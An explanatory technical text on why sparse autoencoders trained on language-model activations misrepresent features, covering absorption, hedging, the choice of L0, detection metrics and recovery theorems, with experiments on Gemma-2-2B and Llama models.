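To look for absorption in a language model, researchers need a parent feature that they can check on any input. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a token. For example, "starts with S" is the parent of every word that begins with S. They studied Gemma-2-2B using SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

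The prompts gave the model examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ended with a word whose first letter it had to supply. For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe on the activations at that word. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so its weights form a direction in the same space as the atoms. They compared each probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it. No SAE detected first letters as well as the probes did.

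In one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short". Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, and otherwise fires on variants of that word, such as "SHORT". The atom of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

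A small cosine could be a coincidence, so Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used that part of latent 1085. They set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Latent 1085 had a far larger effect than any other. When they removed the probe's direction from its atom and repeated the test, the effect nearly vanished. The model was therefore getting the information that "short" starts with S from the "short" latent, as it would with a merged atom.

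Ordinary feature splitting leaves no such gap. In an SAE from layer 0, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with an uppercase "L", so together they cover the letter.

### Measuring the absorption rate

The absorption metric needs to separate absorption from splitting, and Chanin and colleagues do it as follows:

1. They train a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a legitimate split.
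2. They collect the tokens on which all the latents in the split are silent but the probe correctly finds the letter.
3. On each of these tokens, they estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the score for the correct letter.
4. They count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.

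The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. If a letter has more than 200 missed tokens, the number of absorptions is estimated from a random sample of 200. The thresholds were chosen by inspecting the data, and a range of nearby values reportedly works about as well.

This is probably an underestimate. The measurement misses partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive, and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer, so removing latents at the word's position has little effect.

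SAEBench uses a version without this limit. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, it replaces the removal test with each latent's contribution to the probe's direction. Chanin and colleagues had proposed a measure of this kind, which counts a latent l as absorbing if

(â_l · d_p) / (a · d_p) > τ

Here â_l is what the latent adds to the reconstruction, a is the activation, d_p is the probe's direction and τ is a chosen threshold. This works at every layer and takes less computation, but it shows only that a latent carries information about the letter, not that the model uses the information from that latent.

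Researchers also use "absorption" for other outcomes. In *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), it means that a penalty above a certain threshold favors replacing all the children's atoms with a single parent atom, which is close to the reverse of the gap described here.

### Why changing the width or L0 doesn't cure it

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. These included hundreds of SAEs from Gemma Scope, L1 SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs for the Llama model. Absorption rates rose as SAEs got wider and as L0 fell, but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

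The two-feature case explains both trends. The first-letter feature can be absorbed into a latent for "short" only if the SAE has such a latent, and a wider SAE has room for more latents that each follow a single word. A lower L0 increases the benefit of activating one fewer latent. Using fewer latents and a higher L0 might therefore reduce absorption, but it may not solve the problem.

In the first-letter tests, raising L0 improved the latents' recall but lowered their precision. Average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and about 50 to 100 in the second half. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, while others did best at around 30 to 50, so no single setting suited every feature. Making the SAE narrower causes specific features to lose their latents and makes feature hedging more likely.

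First letters may be an unusually severe case. Almost every common word that starts with S could have its own latent, so the parent has thousands of possible children. A parent with only a few rare children would lose far fewer of its activations. The experiments are strong evidence that absorption occurs in real SAEs, but we can't infer from their rates how often it affects features such as "animal".

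### Using a latent as a detector

If a latent used to flag biased or deceptive text has absorbed children, its firing is good evidence that the feature is present, but its failure to fire is only weak evidence that the feature is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that these false negatives make such a latent an unreliable detector of its concept.

The errors are systematic. In the layer 3 SAE, the main latent failed to fire on "short" because of the word itself, so more examples of "short" wouldn't help. Lowering the detection threshold can catch partial absorption, but not cases where the latent is exactly zero. Reading the texts where a latent fires most strongly, which is the usual check, won't reveal the errors because all of those texts contain the feature.

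One could add the absorbing latents to the detector, but each may respond to only one word, and finding them requires labeled examples of the parent. Someone with enough labeled examples can train a linear probe directly on the activations, and in the first-letter tests the probes did better than the latents. Absorption therefore does the most harm when the goal is to find features that nobody has labeled, the task for which SAEs were supposed to be most useful.

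Changing a model's behavior through such a latent is also unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2-2B name the wrong first letter by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the edit had a substantial effect on average, but it worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since switching off a latent that is already inactive does nothing.

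### Is the merged code just a shorter description?

One can argue that the merge is not a mistake, because the merged dictionary reconstructs the activations exactly and uses fewer latents. Every dog is an animal, so activating an "animal" latent alongside the "dog" latent would be redundant.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, offer a way to assess this argument. They treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else and count the bits required. A rough upper limit for one activation is

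L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the number of latents and B is the number of bits for each latent's value. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7-bit values, this comes to about 1,405 bits. At the other extreme, an SAE could have a separate latent for every possible 128-token text. Its L0 would be 1, but naming the active latent would take about 1,999 bits, for a total of about 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) The sparsest code is therefore not always the shortest.

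They also work through a parent and child. With the firing rates from the four-feature model, 25% for "animal" and 5% for "dog", their formulas give:

| Code | Average L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "dog", each sent separately | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| "Animal but not dog" and "dog", each sent separately | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| "Animal", then "dog" only if there is an animal | 0.30 | 0.99 |

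The reply is correct about ordinary SAEs, which cannot use the hierarchy. If each latent is sent separately, the merged code is shorter than the true one. But sending the parent first gives an even shorter code and keeps a latent that fires on every animal. No code can average less than 0.99 bits here, because that is the entropy of the three possible inputs. The merged code could also reach 0.99 bits if the recipient knew that its two latents never fire together. So when a code can use the dependence between features, description length no longer favors merging, although L0 still does.

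Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar difference on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that many digits share, while sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset.

Although the merged code loses no information, its latents can be hard to label correctly. The "animal" latent would be usable if its label read "animal but not dog". For first letters, though, a correct label would have to list every absorbed word, and someone who sees only that a latent fires on words starting with S cannot know the exceptions. Chanin and colleagues also found that the letters most affected varied widely from one SAE to another. The model itself appears to use the general feature, without the exceptions. When it named the first letter of "short", it relied on the "starts with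 S" component inside the merged atom, the same direction that a probe finds across words that start with S. This is some evidence against counting "animal but not dog" as just as real a feature as "animal".

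## How too few latents, or too few active ones, mix correlated features

Absorption can happen only if the SAE has latents for both the parent and the child. An SAE with a latent for "animal" but none for "dog" still has to reconstruct dogs, and its squared error is lower if the "animal" atom points slightly towards "dog". The atom is then slightly wrong for every animal. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this failure and showed that it can occur whenever a feature with a latent is correlated with one that has none, even without a hierarchy.

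### One latent for two features

Suppose features A and B have perpendicular unit directions, d_A and d_B, and each has strength 1 when it fires. B fires on 20% of the inputs where A fires, and never without A. The SAE has one latent, which we assume fires at the same strength whenever A does, adding d_A + x d_B to the reconstruction for some constant x.

On 20% of these inputs B is present, and the reconstruction is missing 1 − x of it. On the other 80% B is absent, and the reconstruction contains x too much. The expected squared error on an input with A is therefore

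0.2(1 − x)² + 0.8x²

The correct atom, with x = 0, has an error of 0.20. The lowest possible error is 0.16, at x = 0.2, so the best atom is d_A + 0.2 d_B, which doesn't exactly match any input. In general, the best x is P(B given A), because the average minimizes squared error.

Assuming constant strength simplifies the calculation, but a real latent can fire more strongly when B is present. If we let the strength take its best value on each input, the best atom becomes d_A + 0.236 d_B and the error falls to 0.153. Chanin and colleagues found a similar ratio when they trained a one-latent SAE on such data in 50 dimensions. The latent's cosine with B was about a quarter of its cosine with A, in both the encoder and the decoder.

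The mixing increases as the child becomes more common. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for a latent with tied weights at every angle between the two features, first for a child that accompanies a quarter of the parent's firings and then for one that accompanies three quarters. The loss was always lowest between d_A and d_A + d_B, and an L1 penalty weight of 0.1 did not move the minimum. By the calculation above, the best atom contains 0.30 as much of B as of A in the first case and 0.85 as much in the second. The merged "animal" and "dog" latent in the earlier scoring example, where 90% of animals were dogs, is close to an equal mix of the two features.

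*Broken Latents* had already found the same effect with four features. A parent fired on 30% of samples, each of its two children fired on 40% of those, and a fourth feature fired independently. An SAE with a single latent learned a mixture of the parent and both children but none of the independent feature.

### The sign of the correlation

The independent feature was left out because of the SAE's fixed offset, b_dec. Chanin and colleagues found that when A and B were independent and B fired on 20% of samples, the latent learned d_A exactly and the offset contained 0.2 d_B. Because the SAE adds the offset to every reconstruction, the offset works like a latent that always fires, and every feature is in effect its child.

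Including the offset in the constant-strength calculation gives a simple rule. The offset supplies the average amount of B on inputs without A, and the latent adds whatever further amount is typical when A fires:

x = P(B given A) − P(B given not A)

This difference is positive for positively correlated features, negative for negatively correlated ones and zero for independent ones. The one-latent experiments gave matching signs:

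| Relation | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | x by the rule | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | A only |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | A plus some of B |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A plus some of B, if the L1 penalty was low |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A minus some of B |

A stronger sparsity penalty helped only in the positively correlated case. With an L1 coefficient of 0.001 the latent mixed the two features, but with 0.1 it learned A alone. When the encoder contains some of B, the latent can also fire on inputs where B occurs without A, and the penalty increases the loss each time it does. In a hierarchy the child never occurs without its parent, so mixing in the child adds no extra penalty. A negative component of B can't make the latent fire on new inputs either, so the penalty doesn't prevent negative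 mixing.

With a second latent, the SAE recovered A and B exactly under both kinds of ordinary correlation, even with the low coefficient of 0.001. Correlation alone therefore did not cause mixing when every feature had a latent. For a hierarchical pair, however, a second latent makes absorption possible, so the SAE goes from mixing the features to absorption.

The encoder also helps to distinguish absorption from hedging. Absorption changes the parent's encoder but not its atom, while hedging changes both in the same way. The original account of hedging therefore predicts close agreement between the encoder and decoder, so a high cosine between them doesn't rule hedging out. Zhang and colleagues instead describe hedging as a mismatch between the two, and argue that it can't explain their results because the median cosine was 0.94 in the latents they studied.

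### Measuring hedging in language models

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues tested the effect of adding latents to an SAE. If the "animal" atom contains some of "dog" only because "dog" has no latent, adding a "dog" latent should remove that component.

They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens and made a copy with 64 extra latents. They then trained both versions on the same further 250 million tokens, so that any systematic difference would come from the extra latents. For each original latent i, δ_i is the difference between its atoms in the two versions. The hedging degree is

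h = average over i of (‖Proj(δ_i, new atoms)‖ − ‖Proj(δ_i, random atoms)‖)

The first term is the length of δ_i's projection onto the span of the new atoms. The second is the same quantity for 64 random atoms, to allow for chance. The measure uses the decoder because absorption should leave the parent's atom unchanged.

In SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536, the hedging degree was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It did not reach zero even at the largest width. Very low L0 slightly increased the hedging degree in BatchTopK SAEs, while the choice of layer made little difference. BatchTopK SAEs had a higher hedging degree than L1 SAEs, perhaps because the L1 penalty discourages positive mixing.

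These scores are hard to interpret as amounts of hedging. The score depends on how many latents one adds, and it kept rising until about 250 were added. Random atoms are a weak baseline because training mostly moves atoms along directions that the activations use. The new atoms lie along such directions too, so a positive score could arise without hedging. The way the score is averaged may also explain part of its fall with width. The 64 new features are probably related to only a limited number of existing latents, so in an SAE with 65,536 latents the average includes many unrelated ones.

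An experiment with one added latent is easier to interpret. Chanin and colleagues took an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents, added one more and continued training. The new latent fired on links to CSS files, which set the appearance of web pages. Of the existing latents, the one that lost the largest component in the new latent's direction appeared to detect "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to CSS files and other resources. We would expect this change if the "rel" latent had contained part of a more specific feature. This is only one example, but with 8,192 existing latents, it seems unlikely that such a closely related one was affected most by chance.

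Hedging also affects comparisons between SAEs of different sizes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that features found by small SAEs persist in larger ones, based on a theorem about dictionaries that describe the data exactly. A narrow SAE describes a language model's activations only approximately. A latent might still be recognizable after the SAE grows, but its direction can change as other features get their own latents.

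Even very wide SAEs seem to miss some of a language model's features, and most features are probably somewhat correlated with others. Chanin and colleagues therefore expect hedging to be normal in these SAEs. That is plausible, but we can't tell from their measurements how large the unwanted component is in a typical latent.

### Enough latents, but too few active

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature fired on 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

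A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered every feature. The researchers then trained one with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents. They started it at the correct solution so that any error would come from the loss, not a bad starting point. Training moved it away from that solution, and the atoms for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0 but none of one another. When the researchers changed the correlation to −0.4, the component of feature 0 became negative.

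Mixing increased as the correlation grew stronger or L0 fell further, and there was none at zero correlation. Below an L0 of 1.7, the atoms were so distorted that they were hard to match with features. The pattern also appeared, with some noise, when the true directions overlapped slightly.

When an SAE can activate too few latents, mixing correlated features can reduce its squared error. Suppose that "rain" occurs alone on 20% of inputs, "umbrella" alone on another 20%, and both on another 20%. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one on each input. With the correct atoms, it misses one feature whenever both occur, for an expected squared error of 0.20. If we turn the "rain" atom to point along d_rain + 0.62 d_umbrella, the expected error falls to about 0.08. The error increases on inputs with "rain" alone, but it decreases by more on inputs with both features.

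Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for tied TopK SAEs without offsets. Suppose latent i sometimes fires on inputs where feature j is present but latent j isn't among the K allowed to fire. If we add a small amount ε of feature j to atom i, the squared error on such an input falls by about 2ε m_i m_j, where m_i and m_j are the strengths of the two features. On all other inputs, the error rises by at most order ε². A small enough ε therefore lowers the loss, so the true dictionary isn't a local minimum.

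The proof explains only part of the experiment's results. Because strengths are positive, it predicts positive mixing for any two features that sometimes occur together, even if they are independent or negatively correlated. But the trained SAEs showed no mixing for independent features and negative mixing for negatively correlated ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the formula changes sign when the correlation is negative, but the product of two positive strengths can't be negative. The offset, which the proof leaves out, is a more likely explanation. As in the one-latent case, it can supply the average missing amount, so that the latents only have to correct departures from that average.

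The proof also applies to a TopK SAE whose K equals the true L0, the average number of active features. K is the same for every input, so the SAE must exclude some active features when an input has more than average, which creates pressure to mix. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to TopK SAEs, but they tested only BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which can activate more latents on complicated inputs. The pressure may often be weak, since the TopK SAE in the earlier test with independent features recovered nearly all of them with K set to the average, though that test would have missed moderate mixing.

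Mixed atoms are a problem for anyone who uses a latent to change a model's behavior. Negative correlations are common in language, so an atom for "French poetry" might contain a small negative amount of "Harry Potter". Increasing that latent would subtract "Harry Potter" from the activation, and the negative of a feature may not correspond to any concept. Positive mixing can produce combinations that never occur in text, such as a single animal that is a dog, a cat and a bird. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixing explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but they did not test steering.

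### Too low is worse than too high

A larger toy model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents and different values of L0:

| L0 | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed features, with the worst damage to frequent ones |
| 11 | Every feature recovered |
| 18 | Many latents correct, others mixed |

The damage at an L0 of 18 has a different cause. When L0 is high enough, the correct dictionary can reconstruct the activations, so the squared error doesn't push training away from it. But other dictionaries that use the extra active latents may reconstruct them just as well, and the loss doesn't favor the correct one.

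This difference affects the order in which to try values of L0. In one experiment, L0 changed gradually during training and ended at the correct value of 11. An SAE that started at 20 recovered the true features, but one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end, so its training seems to have been stuck in a poor local minimum. It therefore seems safer to start with L0 too high and lower it.

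Korznikov and colleagues provide independent evidence that a low value is more harmful. They trained four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, whose true L0 is about 34, with k set to 20 and to 100. For each true feature, they found the atom with the highest cosine, then averaged these cosines. The larger k gave a better score in every case:

| Architecture | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
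| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

So allowing three times the true number was better than allowing about 60% of it. But we can't find the best value from only two settings, and this score doesn't measure whether the latents fire at the right times.

The right L0 also depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with only 25 latents on the 50-feature model, they expected the latents to represent the 25 most frequent features, of which an average of 7.6 are active at once. Mixing was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, rather than 11. Some mixing remained at that L0 because the other 25 features had no latents, which caused hedging. By the same reasoning, an SAE of the recommended width on SynthSAEBench should have an L0 of about 25, rather than 34.

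### Why the correct SAE can look worse

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. They prefer the SAE with lower error at a given L0, and treat L0 itself as a matter of choice. Researchers can test this method on the 50-feature model by building an SAE with exactly the true directions and limiting how many of its latents fire.

At an L0 of 5, this correct SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE with mixed features had an error of 2.73. The trained SAE had the lower error whenever L0 was below 11. Anyone choosing from the plot would pick the trained SAE, even though it matched none of the features properly.

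Plots of reconstruction error against L0 can show how well an SAE compresses activations. But below the true L0, a lower error may come from exploiting correlations between features, so it isn't evidence that the SAE recovers those features better. A new architecture with the lowest error at a small L0 may just be better at mixing features.

### Estimating the right L0

For a language model the true L0 is unknown, and reconstruction error can't identify it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking at how similar the atoms are to one another. If many atoms contain part of the same feature, they will be less perpendicular. For an SAE with m atoms w_1 to w_m, the measure is

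c_dec = (2 / (m(m − 1))) Σ_(i<j) |cos(w_i, w_j)|

This is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of atoms. If the true directions are perpendicular, the cosine between two atoms is γ_i γ_j when they contain amounts γ_i and γ_j of one shared feature, and zero when they share no feature.

To use the measure, one trains SAEs with a range of L0 values and finds the L0 at which c_dec is lowest. In the 50-feature model, this minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It was also near 11 when the researchers reduced the space to 40 dimensions, so that the true directions overlapped, and it was at the expected 7.6 for SAEs with 25 latents. JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar result. Training also brought their L0 close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights.

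The measure c_dec has weaknesses as a test of mixing. It barely responds to weak mixing because it depends on the product of two amounts. If two atoms each contain 0.1 of the same feature, that adds only 0.01 to their cosine, less than the chance overlap of about 0.02 in a space with 2,000 dimensions. Absorption can also raise c_dec. If the atoms for "dog" and "bird" have each absorbed "animal", as in the two-feature case, their cosine is 0.5, so a high c_dec doesn't show which failure occurred. And if the model's own feature directions are related, as the work on concept geometry suggests, the most perpendicular dictionary isn't necessarily the correct one.

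Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to adjust L0 automatically during a single run. Their method estimates how c_dec changes with L0 and uses this to adjust L0, with a slight preference for lower values. It worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because the curve of c_dec against L0 is nearly flat just above the right value, c_dec responds slowly when L0 changes, and letting L0 go too low even temporarily can do lasting damage.

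### The right L0 in Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and compared c_dec with the results of more than 100 sparse probing tasks. For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, it was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. In both models, c_dec rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best at about that L0.

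This agreement is fairly good evidence because c_dec depends only on the decoder and probing depends only on when the latents fire, so two separate parts of the SAE got worse at similar values of L0. The agreement doesn't prove that about 200 of the model's features are active on each token.

In layer 12 of Gemma, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs also did much better on the probing tasks when L0 was high. One possible reason is that each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, while a BatchTopK SAE in effect has one threshold for all its latents. A single L0 could then be too high for some latents and too low for others. The researchers saw signs of this at an L0 of 750. Most projections of activations onto the atoms were closer to zero than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a separate group of projections was very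 large.

Most publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. If the estimate of 200 to 250 for layer 12 is right, much of the existing work on Gemma has used SAEs whose latents mix correlated features.

In the first-letter experiments on the same model, the main latents did best at a lower L0, 100 or less. Those experiments used very few latents for each letter, while the layer 12 probing classifiers could combine 16. A classifier with more latents can compensate for errors in each one, so the best L0 for probing may not be the best for finding one latent per feature.

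*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) also reports a disadvantage of raising L0. For BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, written descriptions predicted the latents' firing less well as k rose from 10 to 160. The paper's explanation is that latents are harder to describe individually when more of them fire together. This matters for interpreting the latents, but it's weak evidence against the claim that low L0 mixes features, because the test doesn't examine the atoms.

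The evidence that a very low L0 damages SAEs is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular target L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, alongside probing tests where these exist. The metric may be most useful for models of biological or chemical data, where there are few labeled properties to test.

### Absorption, hedging and wrong L0 compared

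Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard mixing at low L0 as a form of hedging. A feature is present but its own latent doesn't fire, either because that latent doesn't exist or because the L0 limit keeps it inactive. Adding part of the feature to other atoms then reduces the squared error. The two causes need different remedies, since adding latents doesn't help if too few can fire.

A low L0 can also cause absorption, as in the earlier 12-feature experiment. An L0 limit that is slightly too low produces partial mixtures when features are merely correlated, but when they form a strict hierarchy, the SAE can use one fewer active latent by merging the parent and child features.

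Some remedies for hedging make absorption worse, and vice versa. Extra width reduces hedging but gives more child features their own latents, which can then absorb their parents. Matryoshka SAEs face the same tradeoff, because their small inner groups reduce absorption but are narrow enough to hedge. A stronger L1 penalty can prevent hedging between positively correlated features, but it increases absorption. Raising an L0 that is too low has fewer drawbacks, because absorption and hedging both tend to be worse at low L0.

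| | Absorption | Hedging | Wrong L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause in the loss | The sparsity term favors one active latent over two | The squared error favors covering part of a feature that has no latent | Too low: the squared error favors covering part of a feature whose latent can't fire. Too high: the loss doesn't single out the correct dictionary |
| Dependence involved | Hierarchy, or correlation close to it | Any correlation, positive or negative | Too low: any correlation, positive or negative |
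| Effect on encoder and decoder | The parent's encoder excludes the child, and the child's atom includes the parent | The encoder and atom gain the same component of the missing feature | Atoms gain components of other features. The experiments did not report the encoder separately |
| Effect of more width | Usually worse | Better, though hierarchical pairs may then show absorption | No cure, and the right L0 rises |
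| Remedy | Tied weights in toy models with enough latents; a higher L0 reduces it | More latents; a stronger L1 penalty for positive correlation only | Start with a high L0 and lower it, using c_dec and probing to avoid going too far |

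## What theory guarantees, and whether training reaches it

An SAE recovers the true features if the data determine them, the loss is lowest at the dictionary that contains them, and training finds that minimum. Proving one of these conditions does not prove the others. In absorption, hedging, and the mixing of features at low L0, the second condition fails because some other dictionary has a lower loss than the true one.

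### When the data determine the features

Even if we already knew the dictionary, we would still need each activation to have only one sparse code. This holds when the atoms are close enough to perpendicular, a condition called low coherence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that if atoms overlap too much, different sparse combinations of them can add up to the same activation. One solution it describes is to fine-tune a language model until its activations are sparse combinations of a fixed set of low-coherence atoms. This makes the code unique and largely preserves the model's performance, but it changes the model, so it doesn't reveal which features the original one had.

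*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves a strong result for an unknown dictionary. It assumes M true features, of which at most K fire on any input, with strengths that are never negative. It also assumes that for some constant γ > 0, every vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries satisfies

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where the columns of A are the feature directions. The difference between two codes with K entries each has at most 2K entries, so different codes always give different activations.

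The other assumption, called richness, is roughly that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. More precisely, for any set of K features, the strengths on inputs where no other feature fires must not all lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

Under these assumptions, any well-behaved dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must use at least K atoms on some inputs. If it has fewer than M atoms, it must sometimes use at least 2K. If it has exactly M atoms and never uses more than K, it is the true dictionary. Larger dictionaries that use K or more atoms remain possible.

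A hierarchy violates the richness condition. If a set of features contains "dog" but not "animal", then "dog" can't fire on inputs where nothing outside the set fires. Its strength is always zero on those inputs, so the strengths lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Mutual exclusion also violates the condition, because "dog" and "bird" never fire together. The theorem's conclusion can then fail. In the earlier two-feature case, the merged dictionary has as many atoms as the true one and reproduces every activation, but it needs only one active latent for a dog instead of two.

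Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a different uniqueness result, in which the number of features can be unknown. They require that each input has only a few features, that each feature is reasonably strong when it fires, and that the directions are nearly perpendicular. They also require any two features to fire together rarely. With n features, the condition is

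ρ₂ = max over i ≠ j of (inputs with both i and j) / (inputs with i) ≪ 1/√n

For suitable data, all dictionaries that meet these conditions have essentially the same directions, though their order and scale may differ and one feature may be split among several atoms.

For "dog" and "animal" the ratio is 1, its maximum. Ordinary correlation can also break the condition. With 16,384 features, as in SynthSAEBench, 1/√n is about 0.008, but the ratio is 0.75 in the earlier example, where three in four umbrella texts also mention rain. Even two independent features break the condition if one is common, because the ratio then equals that feature's firing rate.

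The merged dictionary for "animal" and "dog" does meet the co-occurrence condition, since its latents never fire together. But its atoms are 45 degrees apart, which is too close for the condition on directions. So neither dictionary satisfies all the assumptions, and the theorem can't be used to choose between them.

Chen and colleagues tested the co-occurrence threshold with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three features per input and 2,048 latents. Recovery fell sharply as ρ₂ approached 1/√256, or about 0.06. But the threshold isn't universal. In the 50-feature model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, firing rates ranged from 5% to 34.5%, so some pairs almost certainly had a co-occurrence ratio well above 1/√50, or about 0.14. The SAE still learned every feature when its L0 was right. However, that model had no superposition, and frequent co-occurrence may do much more harm when features also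 share dimensions.

### What counts as a true feature

Recovery theorems take it for granted that there is a true dictionary to find. Suppose that every input is either red or blue and is also either a circle or a square. An experimenter gives these four properties the directions r, b, c and s, so the only possible activations are

r + c, r + s, b + c and b + s

An SAE with four latents can learn the experimenter's four directions and use two of them on each input, or it can learn one direction for each combination, such as "red circle", and use only one. If the experimenter's four directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the second solution lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and L1 from 2 to √2. The sparsity term therefore favors the combined features, although none of the four properties is a child of another.

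This is arguably not a failure of the SAE, because four mutually exclusive features, such as "red circle", could have produced exactly the same activations as two colors and two shapes. Even if we assume that the features are colors and shapes, the activations don't determine their directions. Each input has exactly one color and one shape, so adding any vector to both color directions and subtracting it from both shape directions leaves every activation unchanged.

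I think most of this objection is right, but it overlooks some structure in the data.

The four activations, each the sum of a color (r or b) and a shape (c or s), form a parallelogram because (r + c) + (b + s) = (r + s) + (b + c). Four unrelated features would do this only by coincidence. The two fixed differences, r − b and c − s, are therefore evidence of separate colors and shapes, but a sparse loss does not reward using that evidence.

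More varied data favor separate features. With ten colors and ten shapes, the separate dictionary needs 20 atoms and the composed one needs 100, so an SAE with 20 latents cannot give every combination its own latent. If the strengths of color and shape vary independently, no single atom fits every red circle. Separate features are also favored if some inputs have only one of the two properties. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* illustrates this with someone whose window always shows a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for the pair would be efficient, but describing a tree on its own would take that word plus another to say that the sidewalk is missing.

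In synthetic data, a true feature is a direction that the experimenter chose, and an SAE can fairly be expected to find it only if other choices would have produced different data. Nobody chose a language model's features, so researchers need another criterion, such as the shortest description of the activations or the directions that the model uses. These criteria can lead to different features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a latent can respond to a single concept and improve the reconstruction without corresponding to anything that matters causally. The first-letter experiments used a causal test, so they are better evidence for a real "starts with S" feature than a low loss would be.

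### Recovery with too few latents

An SAE for a language model probably has fewer latents than the model has features, so it can only approximate the activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* covers this case with what it calls the recovery principle. The theorem concerns a dictionary of m atoms, fewer than M, which may use K of them on each input and whose squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. If p_i is the firing rate of feature i, the dictionary recovers that feature whenever

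p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the sum of the firing rates of all features beyond the m most frequent. The constant C depends on how close a match one demands, but not on m or M. Since the match need not be perfect, the theorem is compatible with some hedging.

This guarantee is weak when there are many rare features. If firing rates follow a power law with exponent 2, it covers only on the order of √m features. In SynthSAEBench, T(4,096) is about 9 and the most frequent feature fires on 40% of samples, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless C is below about 0.04. The paper reports that SAEs trained on simulated data recover far more features than the theorem guarantees, so the bound is probably loose.

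The theorem also requires that whenever one feature fires, every other feature has at least a fixed chance of being absent. A hierarchy violates this, because "animal" is never absent when "dog" fires. A second theorem covers families of one parent and two children, in which the parent always fires with exactly one child. If a family occurs often enough, the dictionary has latents whose firing matches that of the parent and of each child.

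The second theorem guarantees the firing but not the directions, for a simple reason. Let p and c be the directions of a parent and child, with strengths z_p and z_c. Then for any number t,

z_p p + z_c c = (z_p + t z_c) p + z_c (c − t p)

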